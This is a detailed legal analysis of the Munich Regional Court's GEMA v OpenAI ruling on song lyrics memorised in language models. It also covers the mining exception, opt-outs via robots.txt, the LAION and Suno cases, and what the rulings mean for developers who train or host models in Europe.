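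The older EU exception for temporary copies, Article 5(1) of the InfoSoc Directive, also supports it. That exception expressly covers copies that are "transient or incidental" and form an essential part of a technological process, if they meet some further conditions. EU lawmakers had therefore already written a rule for by-products, but they limited it to temporary copies and put nothing similar into Article 4.

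The court reads Section 44b(2) as covering only copies that are necessary for mining. OpenAI could still argue that some memorised text meets this test, because it says nobody can completely rule out memorisation. But that would only show that training unavoidably produces some memorised text, which doesn't mean that mining needs it.

A test based on intention would also reward carelessness. A developer that never looked for duplicates in its training data could truthfully say it had not meant to memorise anything. If a more careful developer tested its model, found that it reproduced a famous chorus, and then trained the next version on the same data, it could no longer say so.

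### Knowing in advance whether training is lawful

A developer may discover only months after training a model that it holds a protected poem, when someone else's prompt reveals it. The lawfulness of the training then seems to depend on that later event. Haviv and colleagues would avoid this problem by assessing models on the risk that their outputs infringe, rather than on the information in their weights.

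Under the court's rule, later outputs are only evidence of what the parameters have held since training ended. The developer is best placed to look for this evidence because it has the training data and can compare the model's answers with it. It can check the best-known songs before release, but it cannot try every prompt for every text, so some uncertainty will remain.

Copyright law tolerates this kind of uncertainty elsewhere. For example, a songwriter who unknowingly repeats someone else's melody from memory infringes copyright. German law softens this somewhat, because a claimant can get an injunction without proving fault but can claim damages only if the infringement was intentional or negligent. A developer that tested its model carefully and missed an obscure poem would have to stop using the copy but might owe nothing for past use. The court ordered OpenAI to pay damages, so it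 did not see the nine songs as such a case.

### Why the court refused an analogy

A court can sometimes apply a rule by analogy to a situation that the rule's wording does not cover. In paragraph 208, the Munich court named two conditions for this. Lawmakers must have left the gap unintentionally, and the interests involved must be comparable to those in the situation they regulated.

The judges were willing to assume that lawmakers had overlooked memorisation, but they declined to extend the exception to it by analogy because they did not find the interests comparable. The copies that the exception permits do not endanger the author's earnings, whereas a copy in the model, in their view, lastingly impairs the exploitation of the work. Because the exception provides no payment, an analogy would leave authors without protection. The judges contrasted this with Recital 17 of the directive,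 which assumes minimal harm to rightsholders. Drawing on Sesing-Wagenpfeil, they added that model operators alone create the risk of memorisation, while an analogy would make rightsholders bear all of it.

The argument about risk is the most convincing because a developer chooses the training data, can remove duplicates and can test the finished model. Kristina Bach, who wrote "Atemlos", can do none of these things.

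The claim that authors would have no protection is exaggerated. Even if the exception applied to memorisation by analogy, they could opt out of mining and could still sue over the chatbot's answers, as GEMA did successfully. Recital 17 adds little, because the reason it gives for expecting minimal harm applies only to scientific research.

### How far paragraph 209 reaches

In paragraph 209 the court went further and wrote that the mining exception does not cover training on protected works if current technology cannot prevent memorisation of training data. It cited Kaesling and Pesch for this but did not decide whether current technology can prevent memorisation. Elsewhere in the judgment it noted that researchers had found no way to fully prevent models from outputting memorised text. A reader could conclude from the two passages that the exception covers no training on protected works.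 Dornis and Stober reach almost the same result by arguing that training generative models is not mining.

It matters whether "cannot prevent" refers to the model as a whole or to a particular text. Suppose a training set contains a million protected texts, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending up in the parameters, independently of the others. The chance that the model memorises none of them is

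*(1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−10) ≈ 0.000045*

or about 1 in 22,000. The numbers are invented, and real chances vary greatly with how often a text is repeated. But they show how a developer can be almost certain that its model will memorise something and still have little reason to expect it of any particular text.

If paragraph 209 refers to the model as a whole, the copies made to prepare the training data would also be unlawful. Automated analysis needs no permission, so the exception covers only copies, mainly these preparatory ones. Parts of the judgment support this reading. In paragraph 195, the court justified the preparatory copies on the ground that they serve only the analysis, and a developer who knows that training will reproduce some works is arguably preparing for more than an analysis. The court also mentioned proposals for a new exception that would permit "such training"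 in return for payment to authors, and noted that this is not current law.

The rest of the judgment fits a narrower reading better, under which training loses the exception only for the works the model memorises. The court held in paragraphs 193 and 200 that the exception applies to training in principle and covers the preparation of a training corpus. Those statements would have almost no practical effect if paragraph 209 removed the exception for nearly every large model. The sentence also comes directly after the court's refusal to extend the exception to copies in a model, so it makes sense as a reply to the argument that memorisation is nobody's fault.

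A later court could also take a middle position and deny the exception for works that a developer should expect its model to memorise. That would exclude a chorus found on hundreds of websites, but not a report published only in a local newspaper. The Munich court did not need paragraph 209 to decide about the nine lyrics, because OpenAI's models had memorised them. Paragraph 209 is therefore a weak basis for predicting how courts will treat training in general.

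### The duty to delete copies

Section 44b(2) imposes a duty to delete copies after mining. This duty may be the simplest answer to OpenAI, but the court did not use it in its reasoning on the exception.

Even if the memorised chorus counted as a mining copy, OpenAI would have to delete it once the analysis ended, like any other mining copy. OpenAI says that it cannot make a trained model forget a text, so it would be in breach of this duty from the end of training. The exception would therefore cover making the copy but not keeping it in the model that people use.

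OpenAI could reply that the analysis does not end when a model is finished, because developers often train it further on new material or use it to build the next one. That might justify keeping the model for internal use, but it hardly justifies letting the public obtain song lyrics from it.

A more interesting reply is that the parameters are also the result of mining. Copyright does not stop miners from keeping the information they have gathered. In older forms of mining, the copied articles and the findings were usually in separate files, so a miner could delete the articles and keep the findings. OpenAI cannot delete the copy in the parameters without damaging or discarding the information it gathered, and the directive has no rule for this conflict.

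### The three-step test

Even a copy that falls within an EU copyright exception must pass the three-step test. The test limits exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably prejudice the rightsholder's legitimate interests. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Every breath you take is intertextual* (2025) traces the test to Article 9(2) of the Berne Convention, an international copyright treaty, and notes that later treaties and Article 5(5) of the InfoSoc Directive repeat it. Article 7(2) of the 2019 directive applies it to the mining exceptions.

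The three-step test can only narrow an exception, so it cannot help OpenAI. If an appeal court held that Article 4 covers memorised text, GEMA could use the test as a fallback argument. The Munich court did not mention the test in its reasons on Section 44b, but its findings in paragraph 208 about impaired exploitation and injured interests closely resemble the test's last two conditions.

GEMA could argue that the model conflicts with the normal exploitation of lyrics, because showing lyrics to readers is an ordinary use of them and a model that can do this for anyone takes over that use. OpenAI could answer that the conflict comes from the chatbot's outputs, which GEMA can stop separately, and that a copy no user ever sees doesn't take readers away from anyone.

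Wyczik wants economic evidence of prejudice to the lyricists, and asks how much harm an incidental output does when the lyrics are already widely available online. GEMA might find this hard to answer, because it told the court that it had granted no licences for online use of the nine lyrics and that its licensing model for generative AI covered musical songs, not these texts. It would therefore have to rely on the licence fees it could have earned and on the fact that the exception provides no payment. The lack of payment is probably its stronger argument, since Senftleben thinks payment can keep the harm reasonable.

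Szpunar concluded that training in general passes the test, but Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, criticises the economic basis of his opinion. Schrepel counts 34 premises about markets in it, 18 of them without a source. According to Schrepel, the most important premise is that publishers can bargain with companies such as Google, and no competition authority has found that they can. If Schrepel is right, Wyczik's demand for economic evidence is a problem for the exception's defenders as well as its critics.

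### Like Company v Google

The Court of Justice can settle the meaning of Article 4 for the whole EU. The Munich court expected it to address training in Like Company v Google (case C-250/25), but that case is not well suited to settling that meaning.

*Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the facts of the Like Company case. Like Company runs free, advertising-funded websites, including one about Lake Balaton in Hungary. In July 2023 that site reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. When a user later asked Gemini for a summary, the chatbot described a 25-metre pool and criticism of the plan, neither of which was in the article. Like Company claims only the press publishers' right in its articles, not copyright.

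The Hungarian court asked whether training falls within the publisher's reproduction right and whether the mining exception permits it. Its other two questions concern the chatbot's answers. According to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright*, Like Company argued that training falls outside the exception because it caused economic harm and did not serve scientific research. Economic harm is a matter for the three-step test, and the lack of a research purpose does not rule out Article 4, which is open to commercial miners.

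As early as May 2025, *Do AI models dream of dolphins in Lake Balaton* (2025), on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, called AI training the "billion-euro question" but found its connection to the facts "spurious at best". Szpunar's advice not to answer the training questions reflects the same mismatch between the questions and the facts.

In his opinion, Szpunar asks whether the exception covers reproductions made "for the purposes of LLM training". Both OpenAI and GEMA could use that phrase in the dispute over memorised lyrics, because it does not by itself settle whether the copy of a lyric in the model's parameters was made for training or merely resulted from it.

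Most of his advice to the judges concerns answers based on articles that Gemini retrieves from the web in real time. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of his test, an answer based on a lawfully accessed article infringes only if it reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. The provider is responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken suitable measures to counter them credibly and effectively.

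Developers would probably prefer a standard of this kind to the Munich court's rule for models, under which no precaution makes a memorised copy lawful. But Szpunar proposed the standard for a chatbot's answers, and a court would have to go considerably further to apply it to text inside a model's parameters.

How far training and outputs should be treated separately was already controversial at the hearing. In *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, Guadamuz (2026) called one line of Szpunar's questions "particularly problematic". *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio and Guadamuz, 2026), which Guadamuz wrote with other scholars and Google funded, also studies the case at length.

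The judges have begun deliberating. On 4 November 2026, Cornelißen reported that they had set no date for the judgment. If they answer the questions on training, their interpretation will also bind other national courts that face the same problem, including those in Munich.

### OpenAI's appeal

If the Court of Justice follows Szpunar's advice, the German courts will have to address the question first. OpenAI's appeal is pending at the Higher Regional Court Munich, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*. Meanwhile, the lower court kept to its view in the Suno case, where it also ordered damages, according to Rath's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrecht gegen KI-Musikfirma* (2026).

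If the appeal court finds that the models' parameters hold no copies in the legal sense, it will not need to decide whether the exception covers the models. OpenAI can challenge the first court's legal reasoning more easily than its findings of fact, because German appeal courts generally accept those findings unless they see concrete reasons to doubt them.

The appeal court could also refer the case to the Court of Justice. According to Hogan Lovells, both OpenAI and GEMA had suggested this to the Munich court. Like that court, the appeal court may choose whether to refer, as long as the parties can still challenge its decision. A court of last instance must refer if the outcome depends on a question of EU law, unless the Court of Justice has already answered that question or the answer is beyond reasonable doubt.

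Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which hears further appeals on points of law, would normally be the court of last instance in this case. It would struggle to call the answer beyond doubt when the Munich judges saw no clear prevailing opinion and Szpunar called some of his views provisional. To get a useful answer, a German court would have to ask specifically about text that remains in a model after training, because the Hungarian questions cover only training in general.

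## Lawful access and opt-outs: the conditions the court left undecided

Even if the appeal court decided that keeping a lyric in the model's parameters serves mining, the general mining exception would still depend on two other conditions. It requires lawful access to the work, and it does not apply if the rightsholder has validly reserved the right to mine it. The Munich court ruled on neither condition, because OpenAI's defence had already failed on the purpose of the copies.

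The same judges returned to these conditions in July 2026, when they decided GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. They ruled on lawful access but again left the opt-out undecided.

### GEMA's reservation of rights

GEMA took several steps after Section 44b came into force in June 2021. LG München I sets them out in paragraphs 7 and 32:

| GEMA's step | Date | Difficulty for GEMA |
|---|---|---|
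| It changes its standard contract so that it may declare reservations for its members | May 2022 | The change gives GEMA the power to opt out but is not itself an opt-out |
| Its terms for online music require licensees to declare a reservation | 2023 | The terms bind only websites with a licence from GEMA |
| It puts a notice on its own website, since 2024 in the imprint (the page that identifies a German site's operator) | After June 2021 | A crawler that copies lyrics from other sites may never visit GEMA's |
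| It writes to the defendants' parent company and points out the notice | 19 December 2023 | A letter is not machine-readable |

OpenAI replied that only robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers, counted as machine-readable. It added that the crawled pages had not blocked Common Crawl.

The claim about robots.txt is too strong. Neither Article 4 nor Section 44b mentions the file, and under the directive's recitals, a website's terms and conditions are a suitable way to reserve rights.

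OpenAI has a better argument about where GEMA put its notice, because the lyrics in the training data came from other websites. GEMA's licence terms do little to weaken that argument, since GEMA itself says it never licensed the nine lyrics for online use. A site that published "Bochum" had therefore probably never agreed to GEMA's terms for that song.

The dates also weaken GEMA's position. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, nine months before the letter, and must have collected the training data earlier, perhaps before GEMA changed its contract. GPT-4o followed in May 2024, so GEMA's notice may have come in time for some of that model's data. An appeal court might therefore have to find out when OpenAI copied each lyric.

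Because of the letter, OpenAI's parent company knew from December 2023 that GEMA objected to mining. But the rule is formal, so knowing about an objection does not replace a machine-readable reservation. The letter could still matter for negligence, and so for damages.

It is also unclear which side must prove whether rights were reserved. In the Suno case, which LG München I (2026) decided on 31 July, GEMA argued that the developer must show that no reservation existed, or at least disclose where it obtained each work, who had published it there and whether that source carried an opt-out. Suno argued that GEMA must prove that each song had a machine-readable reservation when it was copied. The judges did not decide who was right. GEMA's rule seems fairer for web-scale training, because only the developer knows which pages it copied and when.

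### How robots.txt works

The operator of a website puts a text file named robots.txt at the top level of the site. A crawler that follows the convention loads this file first, looks for instructions under its own name and skips the addresses listed there. Two lines are enough to keep CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, away from a folder of lyrics:

```
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /lyrics/
```

The top line names the crawler and the bottom line names the part of the site it should avoid. An asterisk in place of "CCBot" would apply the rule to every crawler. The file is only a request, so a crawler can still load the pages if its operator ignores it.

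These robots.txt lines do not identify a song or its author. If Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken" appears on 200 lyrics websites and 180 of them block Common Crawl, the crawler can still copy the song from the other 20. Mey cannot block it there himself, because only each site's operator can edit its robots.txt file.

The file also controls only whether a crawler may visit a site, not how the collected text is used. Common Crawl's collection serves academic researchers as well as AI companies, so blocking its crawler, CCBot, shuts out both. An operator who leaves CCBot unblocked may never have thought about AI.

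Section 44b, by contrast, gives the opt-out to the rightsholder and attaches it to the work. On a literal reading, a valid reservation for "Über den Wolken" would apply wherever the song appears, including on websites that don't block crawlers. That would protect Mey well, but a crawler that finds the song on a fan's page has no practical way to discover a reservation made elsewhere. If the reservation has to be on the page the crawler copies, Mey depends on strangers to declare it for him. The German Act does not specify which rule applies, and for song lyrics this probably matters more than whether robots.txt is the only valid format.

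### Kneschke v LAION

The leading German case on the opt-out concerns a single photograph. LAION, a German non-profit association, publishes a free dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs for training AI. The dataset contains links to images and descriptions of them, but not the images themselves.

LAION built its dataset from an American one that listed web addresses and descriptions of images. It downloaded the images and used software to check whether each one matched its description. In the second half of 2021, it downloaded a preview of a picture by photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock photo agency whose website prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Kneschke sued over the download.

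The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024 under the research mining exception, which gives rightsholders no opt-out. Though it did not have to decide the point, the court said it was inclined to treat a reservation in ordinary language as machine-readable, since modern software can interpret one. Technology's Legal Edge's *Robert Kneschke v LAION* (2025) calls the ruling the first German decision on the scope of the opt-out in AI training.

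On 10 December 2025 the Hamburg Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal, but took a different view of the opt-out. Germany's Federal Court of Justice summarised the ruling in a press release, which CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) reproduces in English. The Hamburg judges held that:

- the preview was lawfully accessible because it was online;
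- comparing a picture with its description is already an analysis that yields information, so it did not matter whether later AI training is also mining;
- Kneschke had not shown that the agency's sentence was machine-readable in the second half of 2021.

heise's *AI Training* reported the last finding under a headline saying that a plain-language reservation is "not sufficient". The finding is narrower than that. It concerns what Kneschke had proved about the software of 2021, and the answer could be different for a later year.

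This could help GEMA, because by the end of 2022 anyone could paste its notice into ChatGPT and ask whether it forbids mining. OpenAI would find it awkward to argue that no machine could read the notice after that. It could still argue that crawlers do not run a language model on every page they visit, and that doing so for billions of pages would cost too much. The ruling also puts the burden of proof on the rightsholder, which weakens GEMA's position.

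The Hamburg appeal court also applied the research mining exception. It counted LAION as a research organisation even though companies can use the dataset for commercial models. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* describes this exception as "broad and unrestricted". Kneschke would therefore have lost even if the agency's website had a valid robots.txt file.

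The Munich judges later cited the Hamburg appeal ruling to support applying the general mining exception to AI training. This is a broad reading of the ruling, because the Hamburg court had found the later training irrelevant to its decision.

The Hamburg court allowed a further appeal because the case raised questions of fundamental importance, heise reports. The Federal Court of Justice scheduled its hearing for 3 September 2026 (case I ZR 281/25). On 9 September, *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) described the court as "poised" to refer the dispute to the EU Court of Justice, with questions about mining, machine-readable opt-outs and research. The German judges will announce their decision on 17 December, according to *Fotos für KI-Training* (Zeitgeistish, 2026).

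A referral would delay the answer but would probably settle what "machine-readable" means. It is less likely to settle GEMA's problem with the location of its notice, because the photo agency's prohibition was on the same website as the photograph. The case also does not raise the question of memorised works, since LAION kept no images in its dataset.

### Lawful access to the lyrics

OpenAI's access to the lyrics looks lawful if the only test is whether a page was open to everyone. But GEMA maintained that the lyrics were online without the rightsholders' consent. An appeal court might therefore have to decide whether a miner has lawful access to a work that someone else uploaded unlawfully.

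*ACI Adam* (2014) gives some support for a strict answer. The Court of Justice held there that the private copying exception does not cover copies from unlawful sources. If the same rule applied to mining, OpenAI would need to show that each page had permission to publish the lyrics, which would be very hard for data that crawlers had collected in bulk. The Hamburg court didn't face this problem, because Kneschke's agency had put the preview online itself.

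Advocate General Szpunar proposed a more lenient test in Like Company v Google. As Cornelißen summarises the opinion, developers may not take training data from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries (online collections of pirated books and articles). An ordinary lyrics website would often pass this test even without a licence, because a visitor cannot tell from the page whether the operator has one. OpenAI would then probably meet the condition for most of its sources, though a court would still have to examine the individual websites.

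### GEMA v Suno

GEMA's case against Suno gave the Munich court a clearer example of unlawful access. GEMA sued over "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5 (A Little Bit of...)". It claimed rights only in the music this time, so the case covers the melody of "Atemlos" rather than the lyrics at issue in the OpenAI case.

Suno had trained its model in the United States on millions of complete recordings, including the six songs. It took the recordings from YouTube, where users can play songs but ordinarily cannot download them. Each recording has a visible address for the page that plays it and a hidden address for the stored file. YouTube generates the hidden address with a complex algorithm that it changes frequently, a barrier called the rolling cipher. Suno got around this barrier to copy the files.

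To show that Suno's model had memorised the songs, GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics, the title and a broad style such as "Disco, late 70s". They ran the same prompt from 4 times for "Mambo No. 5" to 176 times for "Atemlos", and filed one output per song. Suno objected that the lyrics had dictated the rhythm and melody. The judges disagreed, because a composer can set the same words to entirely different tunes, such as a slow ballad or a dance track. They also mentioned a 2025 study by Roh and colleagues, in which nonsense words that sounded like a lyric led Suno's model to produce music very close to the original.

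GEMA lost part of its claim because of the repeated attempts. A work is made available to the public when people can access it at a time of their choice, and the judges held that this condition is not met when a user may need 176 attempts. GEMA won instead under the broader right of communication to the public.

#### The finding on lawful access

Suno had copies of its model on servers in Germany, so LG München I could apply German law to them. In paragraphs 308 to 310, the court held that the general mining exception did not cover these copies, partly because Suno had lacked lawful access to the songs.

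The judges accepted that a work freely available online is normally lawfully accessible. But YouTube users have access only to listen and watch, and the rolling cipher exists to prevent downloads, so in the court's view Suno had accessed the files unlawfully. The cipher was still legally effective even though Suno had defeated it, because the law against circumventing barriers would have no purpose if it covered only unbeatable ones.

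The court's reading makes sense because a miner needs a file to analyse, and permission to listen to a song doesn't include permission to download it. This reading does mean that the same song can be accessible for one purpose and not for another. One could object that these songs were "lawfully accessible" under the German Act because everyone could lawfully listen to them. Suno had made a similar argument in its defence under American law, claiming that the cipher controls copying rather than access.

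This finding helps GEMA little against OpenAI, because the lyrics were text on web pages that crawlers could load, and the court did not find that OpenAI had broken through a technical barrier to reach them. It is a serious obstacle for Suno, which would have to overturn it even if a higher court accepted that memorised songs serve mining.

#### Copies in the model

The court refused the exception mainly for the reason it had given in the OpenAI case, and repeated its statement about memorisation that nobody can prevent. Among Suno's new arguments was that a provider who publishes the summary of training data required by the AI Act has done everything copyright law requires. The judges replied that the summary is meant to help rightsholders enforce their rights, which would be pointless if publishing it removed those rights. They added that the EU's code of practice for AI providers expressly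 states that following the code does not amount to compliance with copyright law.

Suno also invoked its freedom to conduct a business. According to the court, neither EU nor German law recognises a business model in which a company may use other people's property for free for its own profit. The injunction would not deprive the public of the technology, since other providers could offer models that infringe no copyright, and Suno could buy a licence. This reasoning answers the constitutional objection fairly well, but it assumes that licences are available for the works a developer needs. That is more plausible for six songs that GEMA manages than for millions of recordings with different owners.

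#### American law for training in the United States

In October 2025 GEMA extended its claim to the copies Suno made during training. Suno objected that a German court had no authority to judge acts that took place entirely in the United States.

The court based its jurisdiction on a special rule that lets a collecting society bring all its claims against one infringer before a single court when the infringer has acted in several places. German lawmakers designed the rule in the 1960s for cases such as a promoter who infringes copyright in one town after another, but the judges held that its wording is general enough to cover acts abroad. They also found sufficient links to Germany, because GEMA has its seat there, most of the composers are German, and the training was closely connected with the infringements in Germany.

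In copyright cases, a court applies the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection. GEMA sought protection in the United States for the training copies and in Germany for the copies in the model, so the judges applied American law to the training copies and German law to the model. They rejected Suno's fair use defence and prohibited it from copying the songs for training in the United States.

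A German court can make such an order, but the judges acknowledged that their power to enforce a judgment, unlike their power to decide a case, ends at the German border. GEMA would need the help of American courts to enforce the ban in the United States.

#### The opt-out remains open

GEMA argued that YouTube had reserved the rights through its robots.txt file, the ban on automated copying in its terms of use, and the rolling cipher. Suno answered that the robots.txt file had lacked the relevant command until at least June 2025, after Suno had collected its data. It also argued that YouTube, which holds only a non-exclusive licence, could not opt out on behalf of rightsholders, and that GEMA's own notice was in the wrong place.

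If Suno is right on these last two points, a composer whose song is on YouTube can opt out only by getting YouTube to declare the reservation with the composer's authority. GEMA said its licence terms already required this. Suno replied that those terms covered only live and scheduled streams.

The court did not have to choose between them, because American law governed the training copies and the court had already found that the German exception did not cover the copies in the model.

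The published OpenAI judgment lists the appeal court and a case number. The absence of both from the published Suno judgment does not rule out an appeal. GEMA can enforce the injunctions in the meantime if it provides security of €150,000 for each.

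## What the ruling means for developers who train or offer models in Europe

The judgment binds only the two OpenAI companies, which have appealed, as Hersey and Westphal (2025) reported a month after the ruling. GEMA can already enforce most of the judgment despite the appeal, and other developers can get a fair idea from the court's reasoning of what they would face in Munich.

### What the court ordered

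LG München I issued two injunctions, one on copies of the lyrics in language models and one on a chatbot's answers. The injunction on answers also covers altered versions of the lyrics. For each breach of either injunction, a court can impose a fine of up to €250,000 or detention of up to six months. Any fine goes to the state, not to GEMA.

The injunctions cite GPT-4 and GPT-4o as the models in which the infringements happened, but their wording covers language models in general. OpenAI therefore cannot comply just by retiring those two. If a newer model also contains the lyrics to "Bochum", GEMA could ask for a fine, though it would have to prove that they are there.

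OpenAI objected that a ban on using the lyrics "in part" was too vague. The court answered that OpenAI could use the outputs GEMA had filed to judge what else the ban would cover (paragraph 136). That is difficult because those outputs range from large parts of "Atemlos" to 15 words of "Männer".

The companies must also tell GEMA how often and how extensively they have infringed, and what revenue they have earned from it, since each began to offer ChatGPT. GEMA needs these figures to calculate its damages, which the court awarded in principle without setting an amount. German law lets a claimant base damages on its own loss, the infringer's profit or a reasonable licence fee. None of these is easy to work out here, because hardly anyone subscribes to ChatGPT to get the lyrics of these nine songs, and GEMA had never licensed the lyrics for online use.

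Once the judgment is final, GEMA may also publish the orders in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a national newspaper, at OpenAI's expense. The court allowed this because, in its view, the case has wider importance and concerns every author whose works developers have used for training (paragraph 296).

GEMA can enforce the judgment before the appeal is decided if it provides security of €200,000 for each injunction and another €40,000 for the disclosure order. OpenAI had wanted the security to reflect its revenue in Germany, because it said a ban on copies in the models would force it to close its business there. The court set a much smaller amount, but GEMA risks more than the security, because under German procedural law a claimant who enforces a judgment that a higher court later overturns must compensate the other side for its losses.

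### Why OpenAI got no extra time

OpenAI argued that the injunction was disproportionate because it might have to withdraw ChatGPT from Germany over a very minor part of its use, which would harm education, research and the economy. If the court granted the injunction anyway, OpenAI wanted at least six months to adapt.

The court left open whether a copyright injunction can ever be disproportionate. German patent law has an express rule on this, while the Copyright Act mentions proportionality only for claims such as the destruction or recall of infringing copies. The judges held that OpenAI would fail the strict test for disproportionality in any case (paragraphs 227 and 228), because it had shown no hardship beyond what injunctions always cause. The interests of third parties count only indirectly, and other companies could still offer non-infringing models. OpenAI could also take a licence.

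The last two reasons are weaker than the rest. The court named no large model free of memorised text, and it had recorded that researchers knew of no complete way to prevent models from outputting such text. GEMA's licensing model for generative AI did not cover these lyrics, and GEMA told the court that it had not offered OpenAI any particular terms, so OpenAI would have had to negotiate a licence. It was in a reasonable position to do so, because German collecting societies must generally license on reasonable terms, a duty OpenAI itself invoked.

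The court's refusal of a grace period is easier to defend. GEMA sent its warning letter on 6 November 2024, more than a year before the judgment, and OpenAI told the court that training a new model takes six months (paragraph 229). The refusal is fair for nine known texts, since a developer can search its training data for them and remove them. It would have been much less fair if GEMA had demanded the removal of its whole repertoire.

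### Why the court found negligence

Section 100 of the German Act allows infringers who acted neither intentionally nor negligently to pay compensation instead of complying with an injunction, if compliance would cause them disproportionate harm.

The court found OpenAI negligent, holding in paragraph 232 that it had known since 2021 at the latest that its models memorise training data. ChatGPT launched in November 2022, so the finding covers the whole time the service has existed. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues published a study that extracted training data from GPT-2. OpenAI's parent company had helped to confirm that more than 600 of the extracted samples were word-for-word training text, and a co-author worked there when the study appeared. In 2023 researchers also extracted training data from GPT-3.5-turbo, and they informed the parent company before publishing.

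OpenAI also argued that it had made an excusable mistake about unsettled law. The judges agreed that the law was unsettled but held that this was not enough to excuse OpenAI (paragraph 233). A mistake of law excuses only those who took proper care and had no reason to expect a court to disagree with them. OpenAI had not claimed to have taken legal advice.

Some of this evidence concerns only OpenAI, but a small developer would probably not gain much by arguing that nobody had warned it about its own model. The 2021 study was public, and German courts expect anyone who uses a protected work to check carefully that they are allowed to. Since the November 2025 ruling, it has been even harder to plead ignorance.

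### From web page to chatbot

Suppose a company in Berlin wants to train a German-language model on web pages and offer it as a chatbot. The Munich court's reasoning affects each stage differently.

#### Collecting the texts

The general mining exception covers the saved web pages and the training files if the company meets its conditions. It is still unclear what counts as a valid opt-out and who must prove that one existed.

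The company should therefore record each page's address, the date it copied the page and the robots.txt instructions in force that day. A developer with good records would not have to rely on OpenAI's argument in court that it could not reasonably name every source of the lyrics.

#### Training the model

The exception probably covers short-lived copies in the computer's memory during training, but not protected text that stays in the parameters. The main uncertainty is whether paragraph 209 applies to whole models or only to particular texts. If a higher court applied it to whole models, the Berlin company would need permission for every protected text from the start.

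#### Testing for memorisation

Before releasing a model, a developer can ask it for well-known songs and poems by title, as GEMA's lawyers did. The developer can then give the model the opening lines and ask for the rest, and automatically compare the answers with the training data.

Title questions only find texts that someone thinks to ask about. The court also mentions entropy, which measures how widely the model's predictions spread at each step:

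*H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i*

If one candidate for the next token has a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. If 16 candidates are equally likely, it is 4 bits. A long passage with entropy close to zero may be memorized, because the model gives almost no probability to any other wording. The Lord's Prayer and standard contract clauses will also have low entropy, so someone still has to check which passages copyright protects.

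A developer must also decide how long a match has to be to count. Researchers usually require 50 tokens, but the Munich court found 15 words of "Männer" sufficient. A developer that used the 50-token minimum could miss a shorter match and lose in court over it.

Testing also creates a legal difficulty, because the company needs the original texts for comparison but Section 44b(2) requires it to delete them once they are no longer needed for mining. It can test before deleting them, or it could argue that testing is itself mining. The Hamburg appeal court held in the LAION case that comparing a picture with its description is an analysis that yields information. Comparing a lyric with a model's answer looks very similar, although the Munich court did not address the point.

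A company that finds its model has memorised a chorus and releases it anyway can no longer call the infringement accidental. That is a poor reason not to test, because the court held OpenAI liable for negligence even though it had not looked for these nine lyrics.

#### Offering the chatbot

The mining exception does not cover a chatbot reciting a protected lyric. Offering the chatbot can infringe copyright even if no one asks for the lyric, because the court held that users only need to be able to retrieve it for it to count as available to the public (paragraph 261).

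OpenAI wanted the more lenient rules that courts have developed for search engines and platforms. The judges refused because a platform merely provides infrastructure for what other people publish, whereas OpenAI was responsible for the content of its models (paragraphs 264 and 265).

The court did not say how elaborate a prompt must be before the user becomes responsible for the output. OpenAI's long riddle might be enough, but a question containing a song title is not, even if the system prompt describes the chatbot as a lyrics expert.

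### Training abroad and hosting in Germany

If the Berlin company trained its model in Virginia, German copyright law would not apply to the copies it made there, which is why the Munich court judged Suno's training under American law. But the company would probably want to run the finished model near its customers. OpenAI provides its models from servers in several places in the European Economic Area, including one in Germany (paragraph 4). Installing a model on a German server copies its parameters there, along with any lyrics they contain.

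The copy made by installing a finished model on a server is particularly hard to defend as mining. A developer who trains a model is at least analysing texts, but installs it to answer users' questions. Even if an appeal court accepted that memorisation is part of training, OpenAI would still have to explain why the exception covers the later installation.

The judgment does not make this distinction clearly. In paragraph 205 the court said the copies arose during training, but it applied German law without discussing where that training took place. The presence of the models on a German server is the better basis for the injunction. Hogan Lovells reads the injunction as a ban on storing the lyrics on any infrastructure in Germany.

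Moving the server to Dublin would end the storage in Germany, but Irish law must implement the same EU reproduction right and mining exception. GEMA could sue there, though the Munich court's interpretation would not bind an Irish judge. Moving the server outside the European Union would avoid the EU rules on copies in the model, but the outputs would remain a problem because a user in Hamburg who asks for "Junge" would still receive the lyrics on a device in Germany.

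The same reasoning could affect businesses that don't train models. A firm that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers in Munich also copies the parameters. The court held OpenAI responsible for the copies in the models because it provides the models (paragraph 220), and on that basis such a firm might be liable for lyrics it doesn't know are in the model. This is far from certain, since OpenAI had not contested the point and the court dealt with it very briefly.

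A firm that hosts a model trained by another company would have a better defence for its chatbot's answers, because the court's ruling on the answers relied on OpenAI having chosen the training data and designed the model. A firm that only sends prompts to a model on someone else's server does not store the model's parameters.

### Which measures remove the copy

A developer can stop a chatbot from reciting a lyric without removing the lyric from the model. Since the court prohibited both kinds of copy, the difference matters a lot in practice:

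| Measure | Copy in the model | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates before training | Less likely, but no effect on an existing model | Less likely |
| Output filter | Remains | Blocked if the filter recognises it |
| Unlearning | Weaker, and perhaps gone | Less likely |
| Retraining without the lyric | Gone if the developer found every version | Gone, unless the chatbot finds the lyric online |
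| Licence | Remains, but lawfully | Remains, but lawful if the licence covers outputs |

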